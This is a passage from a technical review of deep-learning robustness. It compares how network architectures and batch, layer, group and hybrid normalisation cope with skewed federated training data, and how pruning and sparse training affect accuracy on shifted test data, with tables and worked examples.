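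Pieri and colleagues suggest that the block structure of MetaFormers matters more than attention. ConvFormer supports this, since it mixes positions by convolution rather than attention and lost only 1.2 points on CIFAR-10. But the mixing operation makes some difference, because RandFormer and IdentityFormer have the same block structure and both lost more than ConvNeXt, a convolutional network outside the MetaFormer group.

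Two further test datasets have natural partitions, and both combine all three kinds of skew. One contains images of skin lesions from four hospitals, divided among six devices by imaging system. The other contains 23,080 photographs of 203 landmarks, divided among 233 smartphone users. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, calculated from the pooled and federated accuracies.

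| Network | How it mixes positions | CIFAR-10, two classes | Skin lesions | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Attention | 0.8 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Swin-T | Attention within windows | 1.9 | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| gMLP | Fully connected layers | 0.8 | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| CAFormer-S18 | Convolution, then attention | 1.0 | 7.6 | 25.8 |
| ConvFormer | Convolution | 1.2 | 9.2 | 29.9 |
| RandFormer | Random matrix | 4.4 | 9.6 | 25.1 |
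| ConvNeXt-T | Convolution | 3.7 | 9.5 | 18.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 36.0 | 20.6 | 25.3 |

On the skin lesion data, as on CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 was far behind and the other seven networks were close together. This pattern did not hold on the landmark data, where ConvFormer reached only 53.8%, no better than ResNet-50 at 54.3%, although it was four points more accurate than ResNet-50 after pooled training. The six MetaFormers lost between 11 and 30 points, while the transformers and MLP-Mixers, whose blocks have the same general structure, lost between 1 and 10. Block structure therefore cannot explain the difference, and attention cannot either, because CAFormer uses it and the MLP-Mixers do not.

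Unfinished training may partly explain the loss in accuracy. On the landmarks, each device took only five steps per round for 200 rounds, and Pieri and colleagues found that CAFormer learned more slowly than any other network. They also used the same optimiser and learning rate for every architecture, which may have suited some better than others. Training for more rounds and tuning the learning rate separately for each network would show how much of the loss in accuracy remains.

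On CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy corresponds more closely to a network's type of normalisation than to its block structure. The three networks that lost more than seven points, ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B5 and ConvMixer, are the only ones that rely entirely on batch normalisation. Pieri and colleagues tested the effect of normalisation by swapping the layers, as the next section describes. Normalisation does not fully explain the results, since ConvFormer uses layer normalisation and still did badly on the landmarks dataset.

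### How much depends on pretraining

The small accuracy losses of transformers were measured in networks pretrained on ImageNet. When Qu and colleagues trained Swin-T from scratch on CIFAR-10, it lost 30.0 points on the hardest split, compared with 1.5 with pretraining, and 7.6 points even on the IID split. Its 64.5% accuracy on the hardest split was still higher than the pretrained ResNet-50's.

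Pieri and colleagues made a broader comparison on PACS, a set of about 10,000 photographs, sketches, cartoons and paintings in seven classes. They gave each of four devices images in a different style, a severe form of feature skew.

| Network | Pretrained, pooled | Pretrained, one style per device | From scratch, pooled | From scratch, one style per device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.1% | 90.2% | 82.1% | 42.5% |
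| EfficientNet-B5 | 97.5% | 89.1% | 87.6% | 60.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 97.2% | 97.6% | 42.6% | 32.5% |
| ViT-S | 96.9% | 97.9% | 57.3% | 49.0% |
| MLP-Mixer | 96.0% | 96.5% | 70.1% | 63.2% |

With pretraining, most networks lost no accuracy, perhaps because ImageNet includes similar classes. Without it, all 19 lost accuracy and their ranking changed. EfficientNet-B5 went from the second-lowest federated accuracy to the second-highest. ViT-S lost much less accuracy than EfficientNet-B5 but was also less accurate, because it had learned less from the small dataset to begin with. Someone without suitable pretrained weights therefore has little reason to choose a transformer because of its small accuracy losses in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

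How engineers use the pretrained weights also matters. Jimenez and colleagues let the devices update only the last layers of two pretrained convolutional networks, EfficientNetB0 and MobileNetV2. Under extreme label skew, both did worse on CIFAR-10 than a small convolutional network without pretraining. Jimenez and colleagues blame the frozen layers, because only the last few layers could adapt to the skewed data. However, they did not train the same two networks in full, so the architectures may be partly responsible. Pieri and colleagues, by contrast, fine-tuned their pretrained networks.

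### Architecture compared with the training algorithm

Most research on skewed partitions has tried to improve federated averaging instead of the network. Pieri and colleagues tested three well-known alternatives:

- FedAvgM adds momentum on the server, so each update also continues in the direction of earlier ones.
- FedProx adds a penalty, (μ/2)‖W − Wʳ‖², that keeps each device's weights W close to the weights Wʳ that the server sent.
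- SCAFFOLD estimates how each device's gradients differ from the average and corrects for the difference.

| Algorithm | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | ConvNeXt-T, CIFAR-10 | CAFormer, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, skin lesions | ConvNeXt-T, skin lesions | CAFormer, skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 59.9% | 93.5% | 97.1% | 67.6% | 78.6% | 83.1% |
| FedAvgM | 80.2% | 93.4% | 97.0% | 66.2% | 79.0% | 83.8% |
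| FedProx | 79.0% | 93.4% | 97.1% | 68.0% | 79.4% | 83.0% |
| SCAFFOLD | 78.1% | 94.3% | 96.9% | 62.2% | 76.0% | 77.1% |

Replacing ResNet-50 with CAFormer raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 37 points, while the best change of algorithm raised it by 20. CAFormer was then only one point below its accuracy when trained on pooled data, so no algorithm could have helped it much. The skin lesion data are a better test of the algorithms, because CAFormer was 7.6 points below its pooled accuracy there. The best algorithm recovered only 0.7 of those points, and SCAFFOLD lowered accuracy by a further six points.

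Jimenez and colleagues likewise found little benefit from alternative algorithms under strong label skew. At a Hellinger distance of 0.9, none of the four algorithms they tested beat federated averaging by more than 1.2 points on any dataset. However, one gained 4.6 points on network traffic divided by date, so the result does not hold for every kind of skew.

The algorithm mattered more for the language models that Piaseczny and colleagues trained from scratch. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. FedProx reduced perplexity from 60.7 to 40.2 when each of four devices held text from a different source, and from 45.4 to 36.9 when all devices had the same mix, so some of the gain was unrelated to skew. Architecture had more effect than the algorithm among pretrained image networks, but this may not hold for models without pretraining.

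### Kolmogorov–Arnold and state-space networks

Newer architectures have been tested less thoroughly. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks learn the shape of their non-linear functions, whereas multilayer perceptrons use fixed ones. Lee, Gong and Kang (2025) compared the two in *A Unified Benchmark of Federated Learning with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Medical Imaging*, using images of blood cells divided among 100 devices. With mild label skew (α = 1.0), a one-layer Kolmogorov–Arnold network beat perceptrons with one, two and three layers under all six training algorithms.

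Lee and colleagues' results are only weak evidence that Kolmogorov–Arnold networks resist skew. The one-layer network did about as well as a three-layer perceptron on an IID division, so its lead on the skewed division may partly reflect resistance to skew. But Lee and colleagues did not compare it with perceptrons under stronger skew or measure accuracy after pooled training. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks also became less accurate as skew increased, though the drop was smaller when each learned function had a finer grid of adjustable points.

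For language, Piaseczny and colleagues compared attention with Mamba2, a newer version of the state-space model Mamba. They used federated averaging to train small four-layer models on scientific papers, code, question-and-answer pages and Wikipedia. The data were divided among four devices in a single, partly skewed split.

| Layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Four state-space | 30.7 |
| Three state-space, one attention | 26.5 |
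| Two of each, in two different orders | 29.3 and 31.3 |
| One state-space, three attention | 32.7 |
| Four attention | 42.3 |

The attention-only model did worst, and the model with a single attention layer among state-space layers did best. The attention layers lacked the fully connected network that follows each one in a standard transformer, and the attention-only model had about 5% fewer parameters. The comparison also had no baseline trained on pooled data. In the team's main experiments, the same degree of skew raised the average perplexity of pure state-space models only from 45.4 to 45.8, so the differences in the table probably reflect how well each design learns language generally more than how well it copes with skew.

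## Why batch normalisation fails on skewed training data

Batch normalisation can reduce a network's accuracy by tens of percentage points when training data are skewed across devices. This happens because each device's batch statistics differ from those of the other devices and from the statistics that the shared model uses at test time. Layers that normalise each example separately avoid this mismatch, but in ResNet-50 they recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

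### Batch, layer and group normalisation

A convolutional layer computes one number x for each example, each position in the image and each channel (a feature, such as the response to a vertical edge). All three kinds of normalisation apply the same formulas to x:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε), then y = γx̂ + β.

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of a set of these numbers, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the network learns γ and β. The three kinds differ in which numbers share a mean and variance. In the table, a batch has N examples, each with H × W positions and C channels divided into G groups.

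| Layer | Numbers that share a mean and variance | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | One channel, at all positions, in all examples of the batch | N × H × W |
| Layer normalisation | All channels and positions of one example | C × H × W |
| Group normalisation | One group of channels, at all positions of one example | C × H × W / G |

*Batch Normalization* (2015) reported that batch normalisation matched the best ImageNet classifier of the time with 7% of the training steps. *Layer Normalization* (2016) introduced layer normalisation, and *Group Normalization* (2018) introduced group normalisation. Layer normalisation is group normalisation with a single group.

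At test time a model may receive a single image, so it cannot rely on a batch. A network with batch normalisation therefore uses moving averages of the means and variances from training. Layer and group normalisation calculate their means and variances the same way in training and at test time.

### A worked example with two sites

Suppose site A holds only class A and site B holds the same number of examples of class B. One feature has a mean of 0 in class A and 4 in class B, with a variance of 1 in both, so it separates the classes well.

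During training, batch normalisation subtracts 0 from the feature at site A and 4 at site B. A typical example of either class then has the value 0, so the later layers cannot use the feature to tell the classes apart.

At test time the model uses one mean and one variance for all inputs. The pooled mean is 2. The pooled variance is the variance within the sites plus the variance between their means, 1 + ((0 − 2)² + (4 − 2)²)/2 = 5. A typical class-A input becomes (0 − 2)/√5 = −0.89, whereas in training it became 0. Normalisation now preserves the difference between the classes, but the later layers did not learn to use that difference in training.

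Federated averaging adds another error if the server averages the sites' stored variances as it averages their weights. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hybrid Batch Normalisation* that this underestimates the true variance because it ignores the differences between the sites' means.

| Stage | Mean | Variance | Typical class-A value | Typical class-B value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training at site A | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
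| Training at site B | 4 | 1 | – | 0 |
| Test, pooled statistics | 2 | 5 | −0.89 | 0.89 |
| Test, averaged variances | 2 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

Layer normalisation avoids this problem. Suppose a second feature equals 2 in both classes. A typical class-A example is then (0, 2), with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so it becomes (−1, 1). A typical class-B example, (4, 2), becomes (1, −1). The classes stay separate, and an example gets the same values at either site and at test time. Layer normalisation does discard some information, since (2, 4) would also become (−1, 1), but it discards the same information in training and at test time, so the network can learn to work without it.

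### Losses with and without full communication

Hsieh and colleagues trained four networks, of which only ResNet20 uses batch normalisation, on their five-site division of CIFAR-10. They compared four training methods. With full communication, the sites share every update after every step. The other three methods communicate 15 to 20 times less. Federated averaging takes 20 local steps per round, Gaia sends an update only when it exceeds a threshold, and DeepGradientCompression sends only the largest updates.

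| Partitions and method | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | LeNet | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID, full communication | 74.9% | 79.1% | 77.4% | 83.7% |
| Two classes per site, full communication | 75.0% | 78.9% | 76.6% | 44.3% |
| Two classes per site, federated averaging | 59.4% | 64.0% | 10.1% | 28.1% |
| Two classes per site, Gaia | 10.0% | 68.0% | 10.0% | 45.1% |
| Two classes per site, DeepGradientCompression | 72.3% | 10.0% | 47.2% | 10.0% |

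With full communication, the three networks without batch normalisation lost less than one point, while ResNet20 lost 39. Client drift cannot explain this loss, because the sites' weights never drift apart. ResNet10, Inception-v3 and a version of LeNet with added batch normalisation had the same problem.

With less communication, the losses ranged from 3 to 74 points and affected all four networks, so batch normalisation is not the only cause. The 74-point loss overstates the effect of skew because it comes from ResNet20 with DeepGradientCompression, which also failed on IID partitions. Among the methods that worked on IID partitions, the largest loss was 69 points, for GoogLeNet. Some of the falls to chance accuracy (10%) look erratic. For example, with federated averaging, LeNet reached 63.2% with 10 local steps, 10.1% with 20 and 55.6% with 50.

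Skew also caused large losses on other tasks. When two sites each held half of the ImageNet classes, ResNet10 lost 8 to 62 points, depending on the method. A face-recognition network fell to chance under both Gaia and federated averaging when two sites held photographs of different people. That network is used to check whether two photographs show the same person by comparing its internal features, so skew damaged more than the final classification layer.

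To check the explanation for batch normalisation's failure, Hsieh and colleagues compared the batch means in the first layer of the modified LeNet between two sites. The means differed by 1% to 5% when the data were IID and by 6% to 61% when each site had its own classes.

They then replaced batch normalisation in this network with group normalisation. They chose it over layer normalisation because layer normalisation treats all channels as similarly important, which works poorly for convolutional networks. With full communication, the network reached 79.2% accuracy on the skewed partitions, as good as on IID ones. The table shows how much accuracy was lost with less communication.

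| Method | Loss with batch normalisation | Loss with group normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 28.7 points | 8.9 points |
| Gaia | 25.1 points | 14.4 points |
| DeepGradientCompression | 68.9 points | 8.7 points |

This is strong evidence for LeNet, but the experiment does not show that group normalisation would recover all 39 points that ResNet20 lost. Batch renormalisation, which uses estimated global statistics during training, helped partially. With two sites and full communication, it reached 75.3% on skewed partitions, against 65.4% for batch normalisation and about 78% for either on IID data.

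Hsieh and colleagues also varied the degree of skew by dividing only part of the data by class and the rest at random. With 40% of the data divided by class, the three methods lost 1.5 to 3.0 points of accuracy. Raising the share from 20% to 80% lowered accuracy by up to 7.4 points. They ran this test on the LeNet with group normalisation, so it measures the harm from infrequent communication, not how batch normalisation responds to partial skew. To limit that harm, they built SkewScout, which tests each site's model on other sites' data and increases communication when accuracy drops. SkewScout matched the accuracy of full communication with 9.6 to 34.1 times less traffic.

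### Changing the normalisation layer in newer networks

Pieri and colleagues changed the normalisation layers in three of the networks from their comparison of architecture families. They again used federated averaging on the hardest split of CIFAR-10.

| Network | Normalisation | Pooled | Two classes per device | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoAtNet | Batch | 97.5% | 20.9% | 76.6 |
| CoAtNet | Layer | 97.7% | 94.2% | 3.5 |
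| PoolFormer-S12 | Batch | 95.3% | 51.5% | 43.8 |
| PoolFormer-S12 | Layer | 95.6% | 91.5% | 4.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Batch | 95.9% | 59.9% | 36.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Layer | 92.8% | 72.2% | 20.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Batch, with FedBN | 96.1% | 59.6% | 36.5 |

The losses are calculated from the two accuracies. Pieri and colleagues print a loss of 26.6 points for ResNet-50 with layer normalisation, but this does not match their own accuracy figures.

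The clearest result is for PoolFormer, whose two versions are almost equally accurate after pooled training but differ by 40 points on the skewed partitions. The CoAtNet result is harder to interpret because its "layer" version has the same figures as the standard CoAtNet, which uses batch normalisation in its convolutional blocks and layer normalisation in its attention blocks. The comparison is therefore probably between batch normalisation everywhere and a mixture of the two. If so, a network can keep some batch normalisation and still lose only a few points.

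FedBN keeps each device's batch normalisation layers separate and averages the other weights across devices. It did not help ResNet-50, which is unsurprising because each device's statistics suit its own two classes, while the test covers all ten. Chen and colleagues describe FedBN as a way to personalise models for each device and say it cannot produce a single global model.

Replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation recovered 15 of the 36 accuracy points that ResNet-50 lost on skewed data. The other 21 may be partly due to a mismatch between the new layers, which had no pretraining, and the rest of the network, which had learned its weights alongside batch normalisation. This mismatch lowered accuracy by three points even on pooled data, and networks without pretraining generally lose more accuracy on skewed partitions. Convolution alone is an unlikely cause, since ConvNeXt,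 a convolutional network that had layer normalisation from the start, lost little accuracy. Pretraining ResNet-50 with layer or group normalisation and repeating the experiment would show how much of the 21 points is due to the mismatch.

Batch normalisation may also increase client drift. Pieri and colleagues found that the weights after federated training were further from those after pooled training in the versions with batch normalisation. This would help explain why group normalisation also reduced the losses of Hsieh and colleagues' LeNet when communication was infrequent.

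### Hybrid batch normalisation

Chen and colleagues kept batch normalisation but corrected its statistics. Each round of their method has four steps:

1. Before training, each device k runs its data through the current shared model and records the mean μₖ and variance σₖ² of each channel.
2. The device then trains. It normalises each batch with a mixture of the batch's statistics and the global ones from earlier rounds. It learns the proportions for each channel, starting from half and half.
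3. The server averages the trained weights as usual.
4. The server computes the global mean μ as a weighted average of the μₖ, and the global variance as approximately Σ (nₖ/n)(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²), where device k has nₖ of the n examples.

At test time the model uses only the global statistics. In the two-site example, the formula in step 4 gives the correct variance of 5. With equal proportions, site A would normalise with mean 1 and site B with mean 3, both with variance 3. Typical examples would then become −0.58 and 0.58, so the classes would remain distinct during training.

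Chen and colleagues tested the method with ten randomly chosen devices per round. They used a small convolutional network for CIFAR and ResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. A smaller α means stronger label skew.

| Dataset and skew | Devices | Batch | Group | Layer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.6 | 100 | 75.8% | 75.7% | 74.1% | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.6 | 1,000 | 61.3% | 52.2% | 51.6% | 65.0% |
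| CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | 100 | 69.6% | 68.8% | 66.2% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-100, α = 0.1 | 100 | 43.4% | 43.4% | 42.1% | 46.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, α = 0.05 | 500 | 21.6% | 14.9% | 14.8% | 24.7% |

Hybrid normalisation was consistently best, by two to four points. Ordinary batch normalisation did as well as group normalisation or better, which conflicts with the earlier results. Milder skew does not fully explain the conflict, because at α = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, two random images from the same device share a class about 55% of the time on average, compared with 50% when each device has two equally common classes. Chen and colleagues suggest that the moving average keeps the stored statistics from straying too far. Another possible reason is that they always used two groups of channels, whereas Hsieh and colleagues tuned the group size for their network. Group normalisation is therefore not a safe default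 for every federated system.

Replacing one part of the method at a time shows that most of its improvement over ordinary batch normalisation came from using global statistics during training. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.6, training with batch statistics alone, while keeping the corrected global statistics for testing, lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 76.3%. Using a plain average of the variances lowered accuracy only from 78.2% to 77.9%, so the error that looks serious in the two-site example had little effect here.

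The method also helped deeper pretrained networks. On CIFAR-100 with α = 0.1, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 55.0% to 60.7%, while group normalisation reached 55.4%. The comparison with group normalisation has the same weakness as Pieri and colleagues' ResNet-50 experiment, because the weights had been pretrained with batch normalisation.

### Re-estimating the statistics on shifted test data

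Stored statistics can also be wrong even after ordinary training if the test images differ from the training images. Fog or noise, for example, changes the means and variances of the network's features, so the stored values no longer centre and scale them correctly. An engineer can correct this by computing new statistics from the test images, which requires no labels or retraining.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, did this for ImageNet-C. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7% when they used all 50,000 images with the same corruption and severity. With batches of only eight images it still reached 48.6%, because they combined the new statistics with the stored ones:

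μ = (N/(N + n)) μ_train + (n/(N + n)) μ_test, and likewise for the variance.

Here n is the number of test images and N sets the weight given to the training statistics. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) independently reports a similar gain, from 39.2% to 48.7%, with a small sample of images.

Schneider and colleagues also trained ResNets with group normalisation. The table gives their errors on ImageNet-C, relative to 100 for AlexNet.

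| Network | Batch, stored statistics | Group | Batch, re-estimated statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 72.4 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 69.0 | 67.6 | 59.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.3 | 65.4 | 58.0 |

In this comparison, replacing batch normalisation helped much less than correcting its statistics. Schneider and colleagues conclude that batch normalisation does not itself make networks vulnerable to corruption. The shift also harms a network with group normalisation, but that network has no stored statistics that an engineer could easily correct. The comparison is slightly unequal because correcting the statistics uses many unlabelled test images, while group normalisation uses one at a time.

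Re-estimation works only when many test images share the same shift. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions together, ResNet-50's error barely changed, from 61.1% to 60.9%, while group normalisation had a lower error of 57.3%. On ImageNet-A, the error stayed above 99%. If the stored statistics already fit, replacing them with noisier estimates can reduce accuracy. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) found that re-estimation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from 62.0% to 58.3%. Both teams also found little or no benefit for networks pretrained on hundreds of millions of images or more, perhaps because those images already included similar corruptions.

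Re-estimating the statistics on a test batch with unbalanced classes brings back the two-site problem. Suppose a model trained on pooled data has class A at −0.89 and class B at 0.89. If a test batch contains only class B, re-estimation moves a typical example to 0, halfway between the classes. *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports a similar failure, in which a model with re-estimated statistics did very badly on the most common class of an unbalanced test set.

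In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied methods that update some of a model's weights during testing. Networks with group or layer normalisation were more stable than those with batch normalisation when batches were small, shifts were mixed or classes were unbalanced. But under severe noise, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation ended up assigning every image to the same class.

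## What sparsity does to accuracy under shift

Pruning can often remove most of a network's weights with little effect on its ID accuracy, but the effect on OOD accuracy depends on the pruning method. Simple pruning tends to lower OOD accuracy, while methods that retrain the network repeatedly, or learn which connections to keep, have mostly raised it by less than three percentage points. These results are averages, and pruning can lower accuracy more on rare or difficult examples.

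### How engineers make a network sparse

A sparse network has a mask, a list that marks each weight as kept or fixed at zero. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so at 95% sparsity it keeps about 560,000. Pruning methods differ in when they choose the mask and how they train the remaining weights.

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero:

1. Train the dense network to the end.
2. Rank its weights by absolute value.
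3. Set the smallest ones to zero, for example the bottom 90%.
4. Fine-tune the rest, usually at the low learning rate (step size) with which training ended.

Gradual magnitude pruning spreads the removal of weights over training. If the target sparsity is s, the network reaches sparsity s(1 − (1 − u)³) after a fraction u of the schedule. With a target of 90%, the network is 79% sparse halfway through the schedule.

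Lottery-ticket pruning takes its name from the hypothesis that a dense network contains a small subnetwork which could reach the same accuracy if trained alone from its original starting weights. To find one, the engineer repeats a cycle:

1. Train the network in full.
2. Remove the smallest 20% of the remaining weights.
3. Reset the others to the values they had early in training, restart the learning-rate schedule, and return to step 1.

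After k cycles, 0.8ᵏ of the weights remain, which is 11% after ten cycles and 5.5% after 13. A variant called learning-rate rewinding restarts the learning-rate schedule but keeps the weights' trained values. Two more extreme methods, edge-popup and biprop, learn which randomly initialised weights to keep but never train the weights themselves.

Dynamic sparse training never trains the full dense network:

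1. Start with a randomly chosen sparse network.
2. Train it for a fixed number of steps.
3. Remove the connections with the smallest weights.
4. Add new connections elsewhere, and return to step 2.

The SET algorithm adds connections at random, while RigL adds those with the largest gradients. MEST and GraNet start with more connections than the target and gradually reduce the number.

Mixture-of-experts models are sparse because a router selects only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts, for each input. If a layer has eight equally sized experts and the router selects two, three-quarters of the expert weights are unused for that input. The model still stores all its weights because other inputs may use them. Pruning, by contrast, removes a weight for every input, so its effects on OOD accuracy may not carry over to mixture-of-experts models.

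### Which compression methods help on corrupted images

Early results suggested that pruning makes networks less robust. Hooker, Courville and colleagues applied gradual magnitude pruning to a ResNet-50 in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019). Its accuracy stayed high on ordinary ImageNet photographs but fell by as much as 40% on corrupted ones, according to *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021).

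Diffenderfer and colleagues suspected the pruning method was responsible. They trained five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with six pruning methods at sparsities from 50% to 95%, and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. Gradual magnitude pruning and fine-tuning after magnitude pruning both lowered accuracy on corrupted images, especially at high sparsity. The other four mostly raised it. The table gives their results for ResNet-18, whose dense version scored 73.7% on corrupted images. Brackets show the change in percentage points.

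| Method | 80% sparsity | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate rewinding | 75.7% (+2.0) | 76.1% (+2.4) | 75.6% (+1.9) |
| Weight rewinding | 74.4% (+0.7) | 74.3% (+0.6) | 74.3% (+0.6) |
| Edge-popup | 74.4% (+0.7) | 76.0% (+2.3) | 73.4% (−0.3) |
| Biprop | 74.3% (+0.6) | 74.6% (+0.9) | 73.4% (−0.3) |

Learning-rate rewinding also raised ID accuracy, from 95.1% to about 95.6%, which is a large step on the probit scale when accuracy is this high. If the trend between ID and OOD accuracy had a slope of 1 on that scale, the ID gain alone would predict a rise of about 1.7 points on corrupted images. Most of the improvement may therefore come from higher accuracy in general. With edge-popup at 90% sparsity, however, ID accuracy fell to 94.1%, which would predict an OOD loss of about three points on the same trend. OOD accuracy instead rose by 2.3 points, so effective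 robustness increased.

Diffenderfer and colleagues also changed simple pruning into learning-rate rewinding one step at a time, using ResNet-18 at 95% sparsity. Pruning once and fine-tuning for longer than usual gave 70.9% accuracy on corrupted images. Restarting the learning-rate schedule raised this to 72.6%, and pruning in four or more rounds raised it to at least 75%.

More rounds also mean more training. With 13 rounds, the rewinding methods train for about 2,080 passes through the data, compared with 160 for the dense network. Comparing them with a dense network trained for just as long, with the same restarts, would show how much of the gain comes from sparsity. The dense ResNet-18 was also a slightly different version from the one used for rewinding. Diffenderfer and colleagues chose the dense network's version because it performed better, so the mismatch probably puts the rewinding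 methods at a disadvantage.

Data augmentation had a much larger effect than pruning. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered versions of each training image, raised the dense network's accuracy on corrupted images from 73.7% to 89.2%. Pruning to 95% sparsity with learning-rate rewinding added 1.9 points without AugMix but only 0.4 points with it.

The gain was larger in a wider network. A WideResNet-18 trained with AugMix reached 91.2% on corrupted images with 96% of its weights pruned, compared with 89.3% for the dense version. The pruned network had about two million weights, less than a fifth as many as the dense ResNet-18, and was still two points more accurate. When memory is limited, pruning a large network may therefore work better than training a small dense one.

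### Dynamic sparse training at low sparsity

*Dynamic Sparse Training Versus Dense Training* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested much milder sparsity, mostly between 10% and 50%. Its main results cover convolutional networks, a transformer and two video networks. The last column of the table gives the range across RigL, MEST and GraNet.

| Network | Shifted test data | Sparsity | Dense accuracy | Change in points |
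|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10-C | 40% | 73.3% | 0.0 to +0.3 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100-C | 40% | 51.7% | +0.1 to +0.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Corrupted Tiny-ImageNet | 40% | 15.4% | +0.4 to +1.1 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C | 10% | 38.4% | +0.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Ten other kinds of corruption | 10% | 40.4% | +0.1 to +1.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Corruptions that follow the scene's 3D shape | 10% | 43.6% | +0.3 to +0.8 |
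| DeiT-B (transformer) | ImageNet-C | 10% | 54.7% | +0.1 to +0.5 |
| 3D ResNet-50 | Corrupted videos of human actions | 10% | 51.1% | +1.6 to +2.4 |
| I3D | Corrupted videos of human actions | 10% | 53.6% | +1.4 to +2.7 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that every algorithm beat dense training in all nine comparisons, although GraNet only tied with it on VGG-16. The consistency of the gains is better evidence than their size, because several are below half a point and the ImageNet results don't include a measure of how much accuracy varies between training runs.

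At 50% sparsity, SET improved ResNet-34's accuracy on 18 of the 19 kinds of corruption in CIFAR-100-C. The largest gain was at 95% sparsity, where SET raised the accuracy of a multilayer perceptron trained on pictures of clothes from 19.8% to 25.6% on corrupted pictures. Both scores are low for a task with ten classes, so this result is weak evidence about networks that engineers would use.

These comparisons mostly lack ID accuracies, so they can't show whether sparse training improved robustness in particular or accuracy in general. In two further tests of ResNet-50 at 10% sparsity, the three algorithms changed accuracy by −0.2 to +0.3 points on ImageNet-V2, where accuracy closely follows ID accuracy, and raised it by 0.5 to 2.2 points on ImageNet-R's renditions. RigL gained the most on ImageNet-R but lost 0.2 points on ImageNet-V2, so its gain probably does not come from higher ID accuracy.

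Augmentation again removed most of the benefit of sparsity. SET's lead over dense training on CIFAR-100-C was 0.9 points without Mixup and 0.2 points with it. Mixup alone raised the dense network's accuracy by 3.1 points, though Wu and colleagues describe the two methods as complementary because the best result used both.

### Domain-aware pruning

Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, tried to remove the weights that serve only particular domains. They started with a ResNet-50 that had trained on several source domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and froze its weights. The method then learns a mask:

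1. Give each weight a number λ, which sets the probability of keeping it at 1/(1 + e^(−λ)).
2. At regular intervals, compute each weight's gradient separately for every source domain. The sign of the gradient shows whether that domain would increase or decrease the weight.
3. Calculate a sensitivity score S. For each pair of domains, score 1 if the signs agree and −1 if they differ, then average the pairs and reverse the sign.
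4. Replace λ with λ − αS, so that the network is more likely to keep weights on which domains agree. The constant α sets the strength of this effect.
5. Adjust the λ values to classify the training images correctly while approaching the target sparsity.

With three source domains, S is −1 if all three signs agree. If one disagrees, two of the three pairs differ and S is 1/3, which is its maximum because at least two of the three signs must match. The score therefore protects weights the domains agree on more strongly than it penalises weights they disagree on.

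Sazdar and colleagues tested the method on five datasets from DomainBed, always on a domain the network had not seen. One of them, OfficeHome, has 65 classes of everyday objects in four styles. The table gives the change from the dense network in percentage points.

| Dataset | Dense accuracy | 20% sparsity | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7% | +0.1 | +2.1 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
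| VLCS | 77.4% | −0.2 | −0.6 | −2.3 | −4.6 |
| OfficeHome | 67.7% | +1.3 | +2.2 | −1.8 | −5.4 |
| Terra Incognita | 54.2% | −1.0 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −7.8 |
| DomainNet | 43.6% | +0.9 | +0.3 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Average | 65.7% | +0.2 | +0.2 | −1.9 | −3.5 |

At 40% sparsity, the pruned network beat the dense one on three datasets, but by only 0.2 points on average. At 80% sparsity, it kept about 95% of the dense network's out-of-distribution accuracy on average. Sazdar and colleagues state that the method keeps over 98% at this sparsity, which is true of PACS and DomainNet, but it kept only 86% on Terra Incognita. They suggest that this dataset's wildlife photographs, taken in different places, leave the network with little spare capacity.

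The gains on PACS also depend on the baseline. In a comparison of pruning methods, Sazdar and colleagues give the dense network's accuracy as 84.4% instead of 85.7%, which raises the gain at 40% sparsity from 2.1 to 3.4 points. Training dense networks with a better method helped more than pruning did. SWAD, the best training method they compared, averaged 66.9%, one point above the sparse networks.

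### Removing whole layers

Pruning can also remove entire layers. The resulting shallower network runs faster on ordinary hardware, whereas a network with scattered zero weights needs special support to do so. Jordao, de Araújo and colleagues (2023), in *When Layers Play the Lottery, all Tickets Win at Initialization*, removed blocks of two convolutional layers from two ResNets before training them on CIFAR-10. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to the full network.

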